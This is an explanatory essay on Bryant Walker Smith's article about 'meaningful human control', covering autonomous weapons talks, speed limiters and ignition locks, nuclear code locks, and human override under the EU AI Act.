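# Bryant Walker Smith's "Controlling Humans and Machines": who should control whom in weapons, vehicles and AI

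## The article and the many meanings of "control"

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human input once someone has activated it. States have argued for more than ten years about whether international law should limit such weapons, and much of the argument is about the phrase "meaningful human control". Roughly, it means that a suitably informed and accountable person must decide on each lethal attack, but its exact meaning is in dispute. In *Controlling Humans and Machines* (2016), a ten-page article in the *Temple International and Comparative Law Journal* (volume 30, page 167), Bryant Walker Smith examined the phrase by asking what happens when machines restrain people, whereas most writers ask how people can restrain machines.

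Smith is a law professor at the University of South Carolina and a former transportation engineer. Most of his work concerns automated driving, which is why cars turn up so often in an article about weapons. He wrote the article for a conference sponsored by Temple University's law school and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict.

Smith limited the article's scope in its opening lines. He assumed that some version of meaningful human control matters, or will come to matter, in international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants). He took no position on whether autonomous weapons are, or should be, unlawful in themselves, or on whether a killing that would be lawful if done by a human becomes unlawful when done by a machine.

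On that basis, Smith argued that a legal principle favouring human authority over weapons could later get in the way of rules that restrict human authority, even where the restriction, such as a weapon lock, would save lives. He also argued that nobody can clearly separate machines that start lethal attacks from machines that merely limit them, because some cluster munitions do both. Both claims depend on what "control" means, and Smith spent the first third of the article on how little people agree on its meaning.

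### From single attacks to whole weapon systems

The British campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision that obliges states to review new weapons, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control". In Smith's summary, the group's 2013 paper on British policy set three minimum requirements for such control over an individual attack: adequate information, positive action and corresponding accountability. The person deciding has to know enough about the target and its surroundings to judge the attack, and has to act to start it, which rules out a weapon that fires unless somebody objects in time. Someone also has to answer for the result.

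Article 36's standard concerns control over individual attacks. If a general approves a weapon for a whole campaign but never looks at a particular strike, it is hard to say by this standard that the general has controlled any of the attacks.

People soon dropped the qualifier. Smith quoted a 2014 paper by the UN's disarmament research institute, which observed that the term "is entering currency without this modifier", so that people spoke of control over "weapon systems" or over their "critical functions". Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Filling the Empty Box* also describes this shift, from Article 36's case for control over individual attacks to the slogan that spread, that all weapons systems should be under meaningful human control. By November 2026 the Red Cross (ICRC) was calling for meaningful human control "over the use of force", in the title of its *Autonomous weapons* (2026). The phrase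 now also appears in discussions of self-driving cars and of AI in medicine, according to Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*.

An attack happens at a particular time and place, while a weapon system lasts for years, so a state can control the system without controlling each attack. It can test the weapon, train the crew, keep the power to recall it, and claim in good faith that the system is under human control, even if no person decided on the strike that hit a particular house. Removing "over individual attacks" therefore weakens the sentence for anyone who wants a human decision behind every strike.

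### Checking and commandeering

Smith sorted the meanings of "control" by what someone controls, which may be an actor or a single action, and by how far the control goes. Control may only check something, which means being able to limit or stop it, or it may commandeer it, which means having full command of it. An officer who can call off a drone strike checks an action, and one who picks the target and fires commandeers an action. The drone itself is an actor, which its crew can check by confining it to a certain area or commandeer by flying it by hand from take-off to landing.

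Smith reads "meaningful human control" as something between a bare power to check and full command. The human must do more than fail to stop an attack. An informed human decision to kill is necessary for the killing but may not be sufficient, and in theory a person and a machine could each hold a veto. This reading leaves room for machines that restrain people, provided that everyone adopts it. Smith worried that many people would take "control" to mean full command.

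Like any term of art, the phrase can have whatever definition its users agree on. Smith's concern was that a definition does not stop a word from suggesting other things to people. An engineer who hears about "control" of an automated car may picture a loop of sensors and actuators, while a lawyer may think of a grant of authority, like that from an employer to an agent. Smith added that the public might imagine runaway cars and killer robots.

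### What the law has made of the word

Lawyers have long worked with the term "control", and Smith used their record as evidence that experience does not settle its meaning. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered whether the United States was responsible for abuses by the contras, the rebels it had armed and financed in Nicaragua. The court held that the United States would have needed "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place, and that providing money, weapons and training was not enough. The International Tribunal for the Former Yugoslavia later preferred a looser test, "overall control", under which a state is responsible for an organised armed group if it finances and equips the group and also helps to plan or coordinate its military activity.

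Smith's footnote for "overall control" mistakenly cites the tribunal's 1997 trial judgment against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. The test comes from the 1999 appeal judgment, in which the appeal judges rejected the stricter approach that the trial judges had borrowed from the International Court of Justice. The correction doesn't weaken Smith's point and arguably strengthens it, because judges disagreed within a single case as well as between two courts.

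Congress deliberately left "control" undefined in its 1934 US securities legislation. According to the House report on the bill, listing the many ways of exerting control would be difficult, if not impossible, and a shareholder with much less than a majority of the stock may have it in fact. The Securities and Exchange Commission later adopted a broad definition based on whether someone has power, not whether they use it, so a person who never interferes in a company can still control it. Applied to weapons, that definition would treat a commander who could have intervened but never did as being in control, whereas Article 36 demands positive action.

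The road traffic treaties come closest to Smith's own field. The Geneva Convention on Road Traffic of 1949 requires drivers to "at all times be able to control their vehicles" or guide their animals, and the Vienna Convention of 1968 has nearly the same wording. As automated driving became a prospect, some Europeans feared that this requirement would hinder it. States on the responsible UN committee disagreed about whether it would, and so, at least implicitly, about what it means to control a car.

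In 2014 the committee agreed on an amendment to the 1968 convention under which a driver still counts as able to control the vehicle if she can "override" or "switch off" the systems that influence how it drives. Smith found this striking because it wrote into law a driver's authority to disable equipment that may be there for safety. But he noted that a system that complies with international vehicle regulations need not allow any override, and that being able to control a vehicle differs from actually controlling it. Even so, the drafters first thought of human control as the ability to overrule the machine, and nobody seems to have asked whether a machine should sometimes be able to overrule the human.

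The parties to the 1968 convention have since added Article 34 bis, which took effect in July 2022. It treats the requirement that every moving vehicle have a driver as satisfied while an automated driving system is in use. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving, without a human supervising in real time. The system must comply with the applicable technical rules and with the domestic law of the country concerned. The parties avoided the old difficulty by leaving the word "control" in place and stipulating when a machine can take the place of a driver. Article 34 bis does not apply to countries outside the 1968 convention, including the United States, which is a party only to the 1949 convention.

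### Describing the system instead

Smith reports that the standards body SAE International "studiously avoided" the general term "control" when defining its widely used levels of driving automation, which instead allocate tasks between the human and the system. At level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates while the human watches the road; at level 3, the system does all of the driving but the human must take over when prompted; at level 4, the system can drive without that help in the conditions it was designed for. This makes it clear who has to brake if a child runs out at level 3, even though it is unclear whether the driver is "in control". The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, rejected levels of automation altogether in 2012, but it too treated humans as participants in a larger system rather than as supervisors outside it.

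Smith proposes that people who want to use the word "control" first describe the control system they mean. They should give its goals, inputs, processes and outputs, as far as a human designer has fixed them, and specify which human or computer has authority over everything the designer has left open. For example, the goal of a car's lane-keeping system is to stay between the lines. Its inputs are camera images, its process is the software that estimates the car's position, and its output is a nudge to the steering wheel. As for authority, the driver can overpower the nudge, and the system cannot decide to change lanes. After that description, saying that the driver is or is not "in control" adds very little.

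This remedy would make diplomats' work harder. A hundred governments can agree on three words far more easily than on a specification. Describing the system would also make them confront the question they disagree about most, which is who has the last say. That is certainly a reason they might avoid describing it, though it may also be a reason to do so.

### In defence of a vague term

In the same journal issue, Rebecca Crootof takes up the diplomats' side in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016). She accepts much of the diagnosis, attributing the principle's immense popularity to a familiar trade-off in which states gain broad support but give up agreement on its meaning. But she sees benefits in keeping a standard imprecise when states are trying to regulate a new technology by consensus. To address the vagueness, she proposes a floor, a minimum that any interpretation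 of the term must meet. Meaningful human control may add to the existing targeting rules, which require distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions, but nobody should interpret it in a way that conflicts with those rules or weakens the protection they already give.

The floor partly addresses Smith's fear. Crootof's approach seems to rule out the argument that a device which stops soldiers from firing on hospitals is unlawful because it reduces human control, since that argument would put the new principle in conflict with the protections it was meant to reinforce. The floor helps less with the subtler danger Smith had in mind, that years of talk about the importance of human control would make governments unwilling to propose such a device at all.

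Human Rights Watch (2016), which wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the legal record. It noted that disarmament law already prohibits several weapons that lack human control, and that other bodies of law treat control as a threshold for liability or for a duty to prevent harm. It took these as models for a new rule. They can be, but a drafter would still have to choose among them. For example, the Nicaragua and Tadić tests both set thresholds for responsibility, but the same facts could meet one and not the other.

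The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define the term in a 2018 paper, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which proposed two conditions. "Tracking" requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. "Tracing" requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one person involved in the system's design or use who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

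Neither condition requires a person to operate the machine directly. A driver may be legally in charge of a partly automated car and able to override it, yet fail the tracing condition because they cannot understand what the software will do next. A weapon that will not fire on an unlawful target could track human moral reasons better than the frightened soldier holding it. This account therefore avoids the bias that troubled Smith, because it does not equate control with the power of the nearest human.

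Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio applied the idea in 2020 to cars that switch between manual and automated driving. They placed the reasons a car might respond to on a scale that runs from the driver's immediate intentions, through longer-term plans, to the aims and norms of other people and society. A car that obeys the driver's every movement tracks only the immediate intentions. The scale is useful, but it does not establish which reasons should take priority when the driver wants to speed and society would rather he did not. Smith's remedy would have started with that question, which is about authority.

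### Human control in the UN talks

The main forum for these arguments is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Its expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. The group chose the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and delegations were still debating its meaning in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025).

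That December's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), made the phrase somewhat more specific by listing measures. Under these measures, a human within a responsible chain of command should assess the legal obligations. States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon may undertake on its own. The weapon should not be able to alter its mission significantly without human intervention, and people should be able to deactivate it in good time.

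The delegates' list is fairly close to what Smith recommended, since it describes a structure with limits and an allocation of authority. Most of the measures, however, are forms of checking. A cap on the number of autonomous engagements makes sense only if one human decision can cover several of them. Lawyers can reconcile that with control over each "attack", since one attack may include many engagements, but it requires less human control than a reader of Article 36's paper might expect.

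The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) urged states to keep the detailed measures on human judgement and control, and described testing and adequate predictability as essential to making control meaningful. The ICRC did not think control was enough, and also asked for a flat prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people.

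The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after heavy cuts. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which cites The Washington Post. They removed the requirement that the weapons be predictable and reliable, and a provision that humans review AI-identified military targets before an attack. That review was probably the closest the text came to Article 36's informed decision on each attack. The report still makes human control and judgement necessary for compliance with the law. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the report did not reflect all the progress in the talks, but judged it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

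States have reached consensus on the words but not on their meaning. In a United Nations transcript, Turkey says it understands that the references to control and human judgement create no standards beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The United States has its own wording in a 2023 military directive, which requires appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. IANS reported in late September that a revision President Trump had ordered in June had still not been released.

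There is also new doubt about what humans are supposed to control. In the report, a lethal autonomous weapon system is any combination of weapons and technical parts "operating together" that can find, choose and fatally attack a target without a human operator stepping in. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), points out that in a network of sensors, software and launchers the combination may change from one engagement to the next, so it may not be possible to determine in advance which components make up the weapon. That complicates Smith's advice to describe the system before discussing control of it.

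The convention's review conference considered the report in Geneva in November 2026 and ended in the early hours of the 21st. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to the Reuters account in The News International, *'Killer robots'* (2026). The outcome was a pledge of further talks to develop new rules within two years. The conference chair described it more strongly, saying that the 128 states had agreed to start drafting an international instrument (The Brussels Times, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026). It is still unclear whether that instrument will be legally binding. According to The News International, some observers and former military officials think states should be ready to try a new process outside the convention, where they would not need all 128 parties to agree.

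## Machines that restrain people: the argument against favouring human authority

Smith's first argument is that a legal principle favouring human control "entrenches the myth of individual infallibility" and could protect the discretion of people who use it badly. Soldiers sometimes fire on the wrong vehicle because they are frightened, tired, vengeful or badly informed, and machines can block some of these errors. Smith's examples include smart locks that let only certain people fire a gun, launch codes for nuclear missiles, and geofencing, a virtual boundary that could stop a weapon from targeting a hospital or friendly troops. But if humans are considered best placed to decide on lethal force in the moment, a system that restricts their discretion may seem as objectionable as one that replaces it.

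It is hard to dispute that people make mistakes and that machines can catch some of them. Even Peter Asaro, a prominent opponent of autonomous weapons whom Smith cites, wrote in 2012 that if technology can tell civilians from combatants better than soldiers can, it should help soldiers do so.

The claim that the principle would make locks look suspect is weaker, because it is a prediction about people's reasoning, which depends on why they want human control. People who think humans judge better than machines have a reason to distrust a lock, but those who object to machines killing because a machine cannot be held responsible for a death have much less reason, since a lock can only prevent a shot. Many campaigners hold the second view, so Smith's worry applies to only some of the support for human control.

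### Two vetoes

Under Smith's reading of meaningful human control, a human and a machine can each hold a veto over an attack, which then goes ahead only if both approve.

An invented example shows how a second veto might reduce unlawful attacks. Suppose soldiers face 1,000 situations in which an attack would be unlawful, and wrongly approve an attack in 50 of them, or 5%. Their weapons have a lock that fails to recognise 10% of unlawful attacks. If the lock's errors are independent of the soldiers' errors, 5 of the 50 attacks go ahead, or 0.5% of the 1,000 situations.

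It is optimistic to assume that the soldier and the lock make mistakes independently, because dust, darkness or a farmer carrying a long tool could fool both. In the worst case, the lock would prevent none of the 50 attacks that the soldiers wrongly approve.

Now suppose the same soldiers face 1,000 situations in which firing to defend themselves or others would be justified. They wrongly hold back in 2% of these, or 20, and the lock wrongly blocks 3% of the remaining 980 shots, or about 29. In total, about 49 justified shots, or 5%, are not fired, compared with 20 without the lock.

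Smith himself noted that a restrictive system that fails to identify a threat could, in an extreme case, leave a soldier defenceless against imminent danger. He added that the greatest challenge for autonomous weapons is the opposite error of identifying a threat that is not there.

Whether the lock is worthwhile depends partly on how often soldiers face each kind of situation. In the example, where the two kinds are equally common, the lock prevents 45 unlawful attacks and blocks 29 defensive shots. But a unit under constant fire might face ten justified shots for every unlawful one. The lock would then block about 294 justified shots to prevent 45 unlawful attacks, which would be worthwhile only if an unlawful attack were at least six and a half times as bad as a blocked defensive shot. The lock would do much better at a checkpoint in a quiet town, where most of the shots that soldiers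 are tempted to fire would be mistakes. The lock's design also matters. A lock that only protects mapped hospitals would rarely disarm anyone in danger, while one that assesses every target would do so more often.

Smith's objection is strong against some locks in some places, but it doesn't defeat the idea. The example does leave out an enemy's ability to adapt. If fighters learned that a rifle would not fire towards a hospital, they could start shooting from beside one, and the lock would then block far more justified shots than it had in trials. Road hazards don't adapt like this, which is a reason for some caution about Smith's driving examples.

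### Limiters and locks on the road

Smith's evidence for a bias towards human authority came mostly from driving. Cars generally don't have speed limiters, or ignition locks that keep them from starting when the driver is unbelted or has been drinking, although he thought each could substantially improve safety. He accepted that such devices would occasionally fail and that, even more rarely, a failure would end in tragedy.

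The history of the seatbelt lock supports Smith best. American safety rules led carmakers to fit many 1974 models with a device that stopped the engine from starting until the people in the front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress barred the regulator from requiring it.

The Canadian case that Smith cited, *R. v. Michaud*, is more mixed. Ontario required commercial trucks to have a speed limiter set to no more than 105 km/h. Gene Michaud, a truck driver, received a ticket for setting his to 109.4 km/h. The justice of the peace acquitted him, reasoning that the rule impaired his "ability to have full care and control" of the truck and so made him less safe, according to Today's Trucking's *Speed Limiter Debate Rolling Again in Ontario*. This reasoning is very close to the assumption that worried Smith, that giving drivers more control makes them safer.

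An appeal judge reversed the decision after admitting a 2012 US study that linked limiters to lower crash rates. Michaud had died by then, and his wife continued the case. In the Ontario Court of Appeal's *R. v. Michaud (G.)* (2015), Justice Lauwers reluctantly held that the rule infringed the right to security of the person, because under precedent a law does so if it endangers even one person in one situation. York University's *A Reluctant Justification* (2015) describes the evidence that drivers need to accelerate past the limit to avoid a collision in about 2% of traffic conflicts. Lauwers still upheld the rule as a justified limit on the right, because slowing trucks made crashes fewer and less severe overall. The Supreme Court of Canada (2016) refused to hear a further appeal.

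The 2% corresponds to the 3% of justified shots that the lock blocked in the invented example. The limiter is dangerous for one driver in one emergency, but it saves lives across all the trucks in Ontario. Smith wanted lawyers to take this wider view of weapons too, treating humans "as elements of a system rather than as users". The acquittal is good evidence of the bias he described, and the appeals show that judges can overcome it when someone shows them data.

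The philosophers Thomas Søbirk Petersen and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen would go much further. In Petersen and Lippert-Rasmussen's *Need for speed* (2023), they argue for fitting nearly all vehicles with a limiter that drivers cannot override. They reason that the state should regulate a product's design when four conditions hold:

- Regulation would greatly reduce the harm that users do to others through illegal use, without causing comparable harm.
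- That use ought to be illegal.
- Regulation would not remove any significant lawful use.
- No other feasible method would be more efficient.

Petersen and Lippert-Rasmussen cite studies suggesting that such limiters would cut fatal accidents by 25–50%. They estimate that this would save 7,500 to 15,000 lives a year in the EU, assuming 30,000 road deaths a year. The recent total is nearer 20,000, which would lower the estimate to between 5,000 and 10,000 lives.

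One objection to speed limiters is that drivers sometimes need to speed up to finish overtaking safely. Petersen and Lippert-Rasmussen reply that drivers with limiters tend to overtake less in simulators, and that a limiter could let drivers exceed the limit by, say, 15% if overtaking proved too dangerous. They also answer the legal scholar Roger Brownsword, who fears that people lose moral agency when technology removes the option of doing wrong. They argue that drivers with limiters still make plenty of moral choices, and that preventing thousands of deaths justifies a small loss of agency. They add that nobody would want a driverless car to have a button for ignoring the speed limit. It is hard to see why that option should matter when a human is driving, unless human discretion is valuable in itself.

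Petersen and Lippert-Rasmussen even imagine a version of Smith's weapon lock, a cheap computer that stops an assault rifle from firing at an innocent person but lets it fire at an attacker. They argue that if such rifles existed, the state should ban ordinary ones. Their argument is persuasive for this device, but they assume that the lock never blocks a shot in self-defence, and so they avoid the problem that Smith thought most serious.

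Lawmakers have mostly stopped short of requiring speed limiters that drivers cannot override. Since July 2024, every new car sold in the EU has needed intelligent speed assistance, which detects the speed limit and warns the driver or eases off the accelerator. The driver can override it or switch it off for the rest of the journey, broadly in line with the 2014 amendment to the road traffic convention. According to the studies that Petersen and Lippert-Rasmussen cite, a limiter without an override is three to ten times as effective at reducing accidents as a system that only advises.

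In 2021, the US Congress passed a law telling the road safety regulator, NHTSA, to require technology in new cars that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. Opponents call it a "kill switch". NHTSA missed the November 2024 deadline for the rule. Smith (2026), in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, told senators that the agency had "routinely missed" such deadlines for years, and cited a September 2025 letter in which two members of Congress were still pressing for action on impaired driving. He also described NHTSA as tiny and said recent staff cuts had been devastating, so a bias towards human authority is not the only possible explanation for the delay.

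Legislators are more willing to restrict people who have already broken the law. In 2025, Virginia and Washington State passed laws that provide for speed limiters in the cars of some drivers with serious speeding records. Alcohol ignition locks, which require the driver to pass a breath test before the engine will start, are already common for people convicted of drink-driving. A 2011 review by Randy Elder and colleagues found that while the locks were installed, re-arrests for drink-driving fell by a median of 67% relative to comparison groups. After the locks were removed, re-arrest rates returned to about the same level as in the comparison groups, which suggests that the locks prevented drink-driving without changing drivers' habits.

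Limiters are also standard on mopeds and rental scooters in many places. So the road examples support a narrower claim than Smith's. Governments will let machines restrain truckers, teenagers on mopeds and convicted offenders, but they hesitate to let them restrain ordinary motorists. This hesitation looks as much like fear of losing votes as belief in human judgement. Governments may find it easier to restrict soldiers, who are not a large voting bloc and already work under orders.

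### Locks on nuclear weapons

For a military example from the early Cold War, Smith quotes the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who wrote that the US Air Force, and particularly its Strategic Air Command, "generally resisted the introduction of technical safeguards" on nuclear weapons, fearing that these would make the weapons harder to use in a war. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later claimed that the command had set the code for its missiles to "00000000", which would have made the code useless as a safeguard. The Air Force has denied this. Smith qualifies the claim with "if true", and the argument doesn't depend on it.

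The Air Force's resistance shows that it cared more about being able to fire than about preventing a mistaken launch. But a code lock only checks whether the people holding the weapon have received the code, without assessing the target. It therefore moves power from the launch crew to the president. Both sides could have said that they were defending human control.

The same is true of speed limiters, through which a legislature restrains a driver. When a machine restrains a person, the contest is often between two groups of people, those at the controls and those who wrote the rules in advance, rather than between human and machine. Smith moved towards this view when he asked for more attention to people other than the one who starts an attack, including the system's designers. This view strengthens his argument, which then no longer implies that restricting the nearest human removes human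 authority altogether.

### A truck in Berlin and the Boeing 737 MAX

*Automation*, a later set of Smith's slides, puts two cases under the heading "Authority". In one, a man drove a hijacked truck into a Christmas market in Berlin in December 2016, and the truck's automatic emergency brakes stopped it after about 70 or 80 metres. The attack killed 13 people, including a helper who died of his injuries in 2021, and it would probably have killed more if the driver had kept control of the truck.

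The other case is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its flight software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. The sensor reading was wrong on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The software kept pushing the nose down after the pilots pulled it up, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

A rule that the human must always prevail would have been disastrous in Berlin, as would the opposite rule on the Boeing planes. A designer could have known beforehand how the cases differ. Emergency brakes stop a truck, which is usually safe even when the system is mistaken, but a plane cannot stop in mid-air. Boeing had also let the software act on a single sensor, so one faulty part was enough to make it counteract the pilots.

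In both cases, the outcome depended on more than who had the override. European rules required trucks to give drivers a way to interrupt emergency braking, so an attacker who knew the vehicle better might have kept going. The 737 pilots could cut power to the motor that the software used, and the Ethiopian crew did so, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the controls enough by hand. Before the first crash, Boeing had not told pilots that the software existed. A pilot with a few seconds and no explanation has little real ability to use an override. Smith's slides cover such situations under the heading "Spurious Authority", which lists time, expertise, information, framing and reliance.

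The slides also point to a compromise in SAE's definitions, under which an automated driving system "may delay a user-requested disengagement". For example, a car could keep steering through a bend until the person who asked to take over was ready. Smith also supports human override in some cases. In his 2026 answers to senators, he argued that first responders should have access to manual controls for moving a driverless vehicle, with appropriate safeguards, because such vehicles may struggle in emergencies, where trained people can excel.

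### The override in the EU's AI Act

The EU has made human override a general requirement for high-risk AI, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit and policing. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

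All these powers give humans control over the machine. As Smith would have predicted, Article 14 does not require systems to be able to stop a human who is making a mistake. It doesn't forbid such systems, however, and it grants the powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a developer could argue that users should not be able to switch off a particular safety lock. Article 14 also restrains people in one case, through a double veto in which humans hold both vetoes. Nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although there are exceptions for policing and border control.

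Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply directly to most of Smith's own examples. The Act excludes military systems, and its amended text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own safety legislation.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt until their designs change significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

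Much of the evidence on whether human overrides improve decisions is discouraging. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), a study of American bail decisions, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better. The study used real cases rather than a laboratory experiment, which makes it more relevant to courts, but how far its findings apply elsewhere is unclear.

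Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, humans and AI together performed worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. AI has improved a great deal since those experiments, so a human override probably helps on fewer tasks now.

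People also defer to machines when they should object. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Ben Green and Yiling Chen gave participants pretrial case files with and without an algorithm's risk score. Participants anchored on the score, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. An overseer who accepts the machine's errors and overrules its correct answers is worse than no overseer, and knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent this.

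The evidence counts mainly against treating the power to overrule each output as a safeguard in itself, and it doesn't make the stop button a bad idea. Most of these studies concern individual judgements about risk or diagnosis. A person may be poor at second-guessing those judgements but still quite able to see that a system has broken down and needs to be shut off.

Regulators could test whether human oversight improves a system's decisions. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts auditors' checklists for confirming that an override exists with studies that measure whether overseers notice bad outputs and override them accurately. Green has proposed moving from human to institutional oversight, according to *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. An institution would have to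 justify its use of an AI system, evaluate it, and then submit the result to democratic review. This is close to Smith's view that the whole system should be examined, including the people in it. If tests showed that overseers made a particular system's decisions worse, the institution would need a reason to keep giving them the final say.

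## When restricting an attack resembles starting one

Smith's first argument assumes that people can distinguish a restrictive system, which limits or blocks an attack that a human has started, from an initiating system, which selects a target and starts the attack itself. In his second argument, he questions this assumption. He argues that the two are sometimes "functionally equivalent" because when a human starts an attack and the machine spares some of the possible targets, the result is the same as if the machine had selected the others.

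### From bomblets to target selection

Smith's example is the cluster munition, a weapon that opens and scatters smaller explosives called submunitions, or bomblets. One attack may release hundreds or many thousands of them, according to the United Nations' note on the *Convention on Cluster Munitions*. With a basic munition, each bomblet might explode at any time, on anything or anyone. The pilot who drops the munition has at least arguably started an attack under human control, although she does not control what each bomblet hits.

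An advanced munition releases submunitions that each search for a single target and destroy or deactivate themselves if they don't find one. The pilot still starts the attack, but the weapon limits how long the attack lasts and what it hits. She cannot make the submunitions less selective. This looks like a restrictive system, and a desirable one.

Smith then imagines further refinements. A submunition might deactivate when it detects a small person, or when it lands near a building that a map marks as a hospital. It might explode only if a vehicle with certain characteristics passes by. Each restriction seems to improve on the basic submunition. But by the end, the pilot has released a weapon over an area that waits for something fitting its target description, which is roughly what an autonomous weapon system does.

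Governments had already gone part of the way in the *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), which bans these weapons. Under Article 2(2)(c), the ban does not cover a munition that has all of the following characteristics, in order to avoid indiscriminate effects and the risks from unexploded submunitions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
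- Each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each submunition has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each submunition has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The self-destruction mechanism must work automatically and be in addition to the main fuse. Self-deactivation means the submunition irreversibly uses up a part it needs to work, such as a battery. A munition that meets only four of the five conditions is still a banned cluster munition, as the Cluster Munition Coalition's *What is a cluster bomb?* explains.

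Smith quoted only the last three conditions, but the first also bears on his argument because it means that one munition can select at most nine targets after a human releases it. The third condition looks odd in light of the later debate about autonomous weapons, because it exempts a submunition from a humanitarian ban only if the submunition can find its own target.

Smith's borderline case is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives into enemy radars. It could count as an automated attack, since it finds a radar by itself after someone launches it. It could also count as the automated restriction of a human attack, in which someone attacks the area and the weapon limits the attack to enemy radars.

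The second description of the Harpy is strained. If an engineer removed the sensor that recognises radars, the Harpy would have nothing to attack, whereas a rifle without its lock would still fire at whatever the soldier was aiming at. This suggests that we can tell the two kinds of system apart by asking what would happen without the automated part. The test works for the rifle and the Harpy. For the advanced submunition, the answer depends on whether the version without a sensor is a dud or a basic bomblet that explodes on anyone. That ambiguity makes the submunition a good choice for Smith's main example.

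### What happens to doubtful objects

An invented example shows the limits of this equivalence. Suppose a weapon's sensors find ten objects in an area. The software recognises three as military and four as protected, and cannot classify the other three. A system that attacks everything except objects recognised as protected hits six, while one that attacks only objects recognised as military hits three.

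The two systems would hit the same objects only if the software classified all ten. In a real war there will nearly always be some objects it can't classify, so a lot depends on the default, which is what the weapon does with those objects. A designer could give a restrictive system the cautious default by making it block every attack on an object that the software does not positively recognise as military. It would then hit three objects, just like the system that includes only military objects. The label "restrictive" is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a system is.

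The law of armed conflict sets part of the default. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers, when in doubt, to presume that a person is a civilian and that a place normally in civilian use, such as a house or a school, is not being used to help the enemy's military action. It contains no similar presumption for an unfamiliar vehicle, so the designer's choice of default could determine how the software treats one. No default helps when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong classification.

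The breadth of the human's order also matters, because a machine's exceptions to a broader order more closely resemble target selection. A soldier who aims a rifle at one person has already chosen the target, so a lock on the rifle can only cancel the shot. When a pilot releases submunitions over a valley, the pilot has chosen only the area, and the weapon largely determines what is attacked within it.

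Smith's claim therefore holds for weapons that people release over an area, but not for locks on weapons that people aim. This is a modest correction, since he said only that the line was potentially unclear. If a treaty banned systems that initiate attacks but allowed all systems that restrict them, a state could describe almost any autonomous weapon as a human attack on a whole province, with exceptions that the machine applies. Limits on area, duration, types of target and number of engagements, like those in the UN expert group's 2025 draft, would close this loophole without anyone having to decide whether a weapon initiates attacks or restricts them.

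### When people rely on the lock

Smith notes that the categories also overlap because someone who expects a machine to restrict an attack to lawful targets may be more willing to start one. Even if the machine works, it now makes decisions that the human used to make.

The earlier calculation with two vetoes can show what happens if soldiers come to trust the lock and check attacks less carefully. In that calculation, soldiers wrongly approved 50 of 1,000 unlawful attacks and the lock missed 10% of those, so 5 went ahead. If the less careful soldiers approved 300 and the lock still missed 10%, 30 would go ahead, six times as many.

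That is still fewer than the 50 that careful soldiers would have carried out without a lock. With these numbers, soldiers would have to approve more than half of all unlawful attacks before the lock made things worse. So reliance is a weaker objection to locks than it first appears, as long as the lock catches 90% of the errors. If the lock breaks down, or tends to miss the same cases that fool the soldiers, their carelessness does much more harm.

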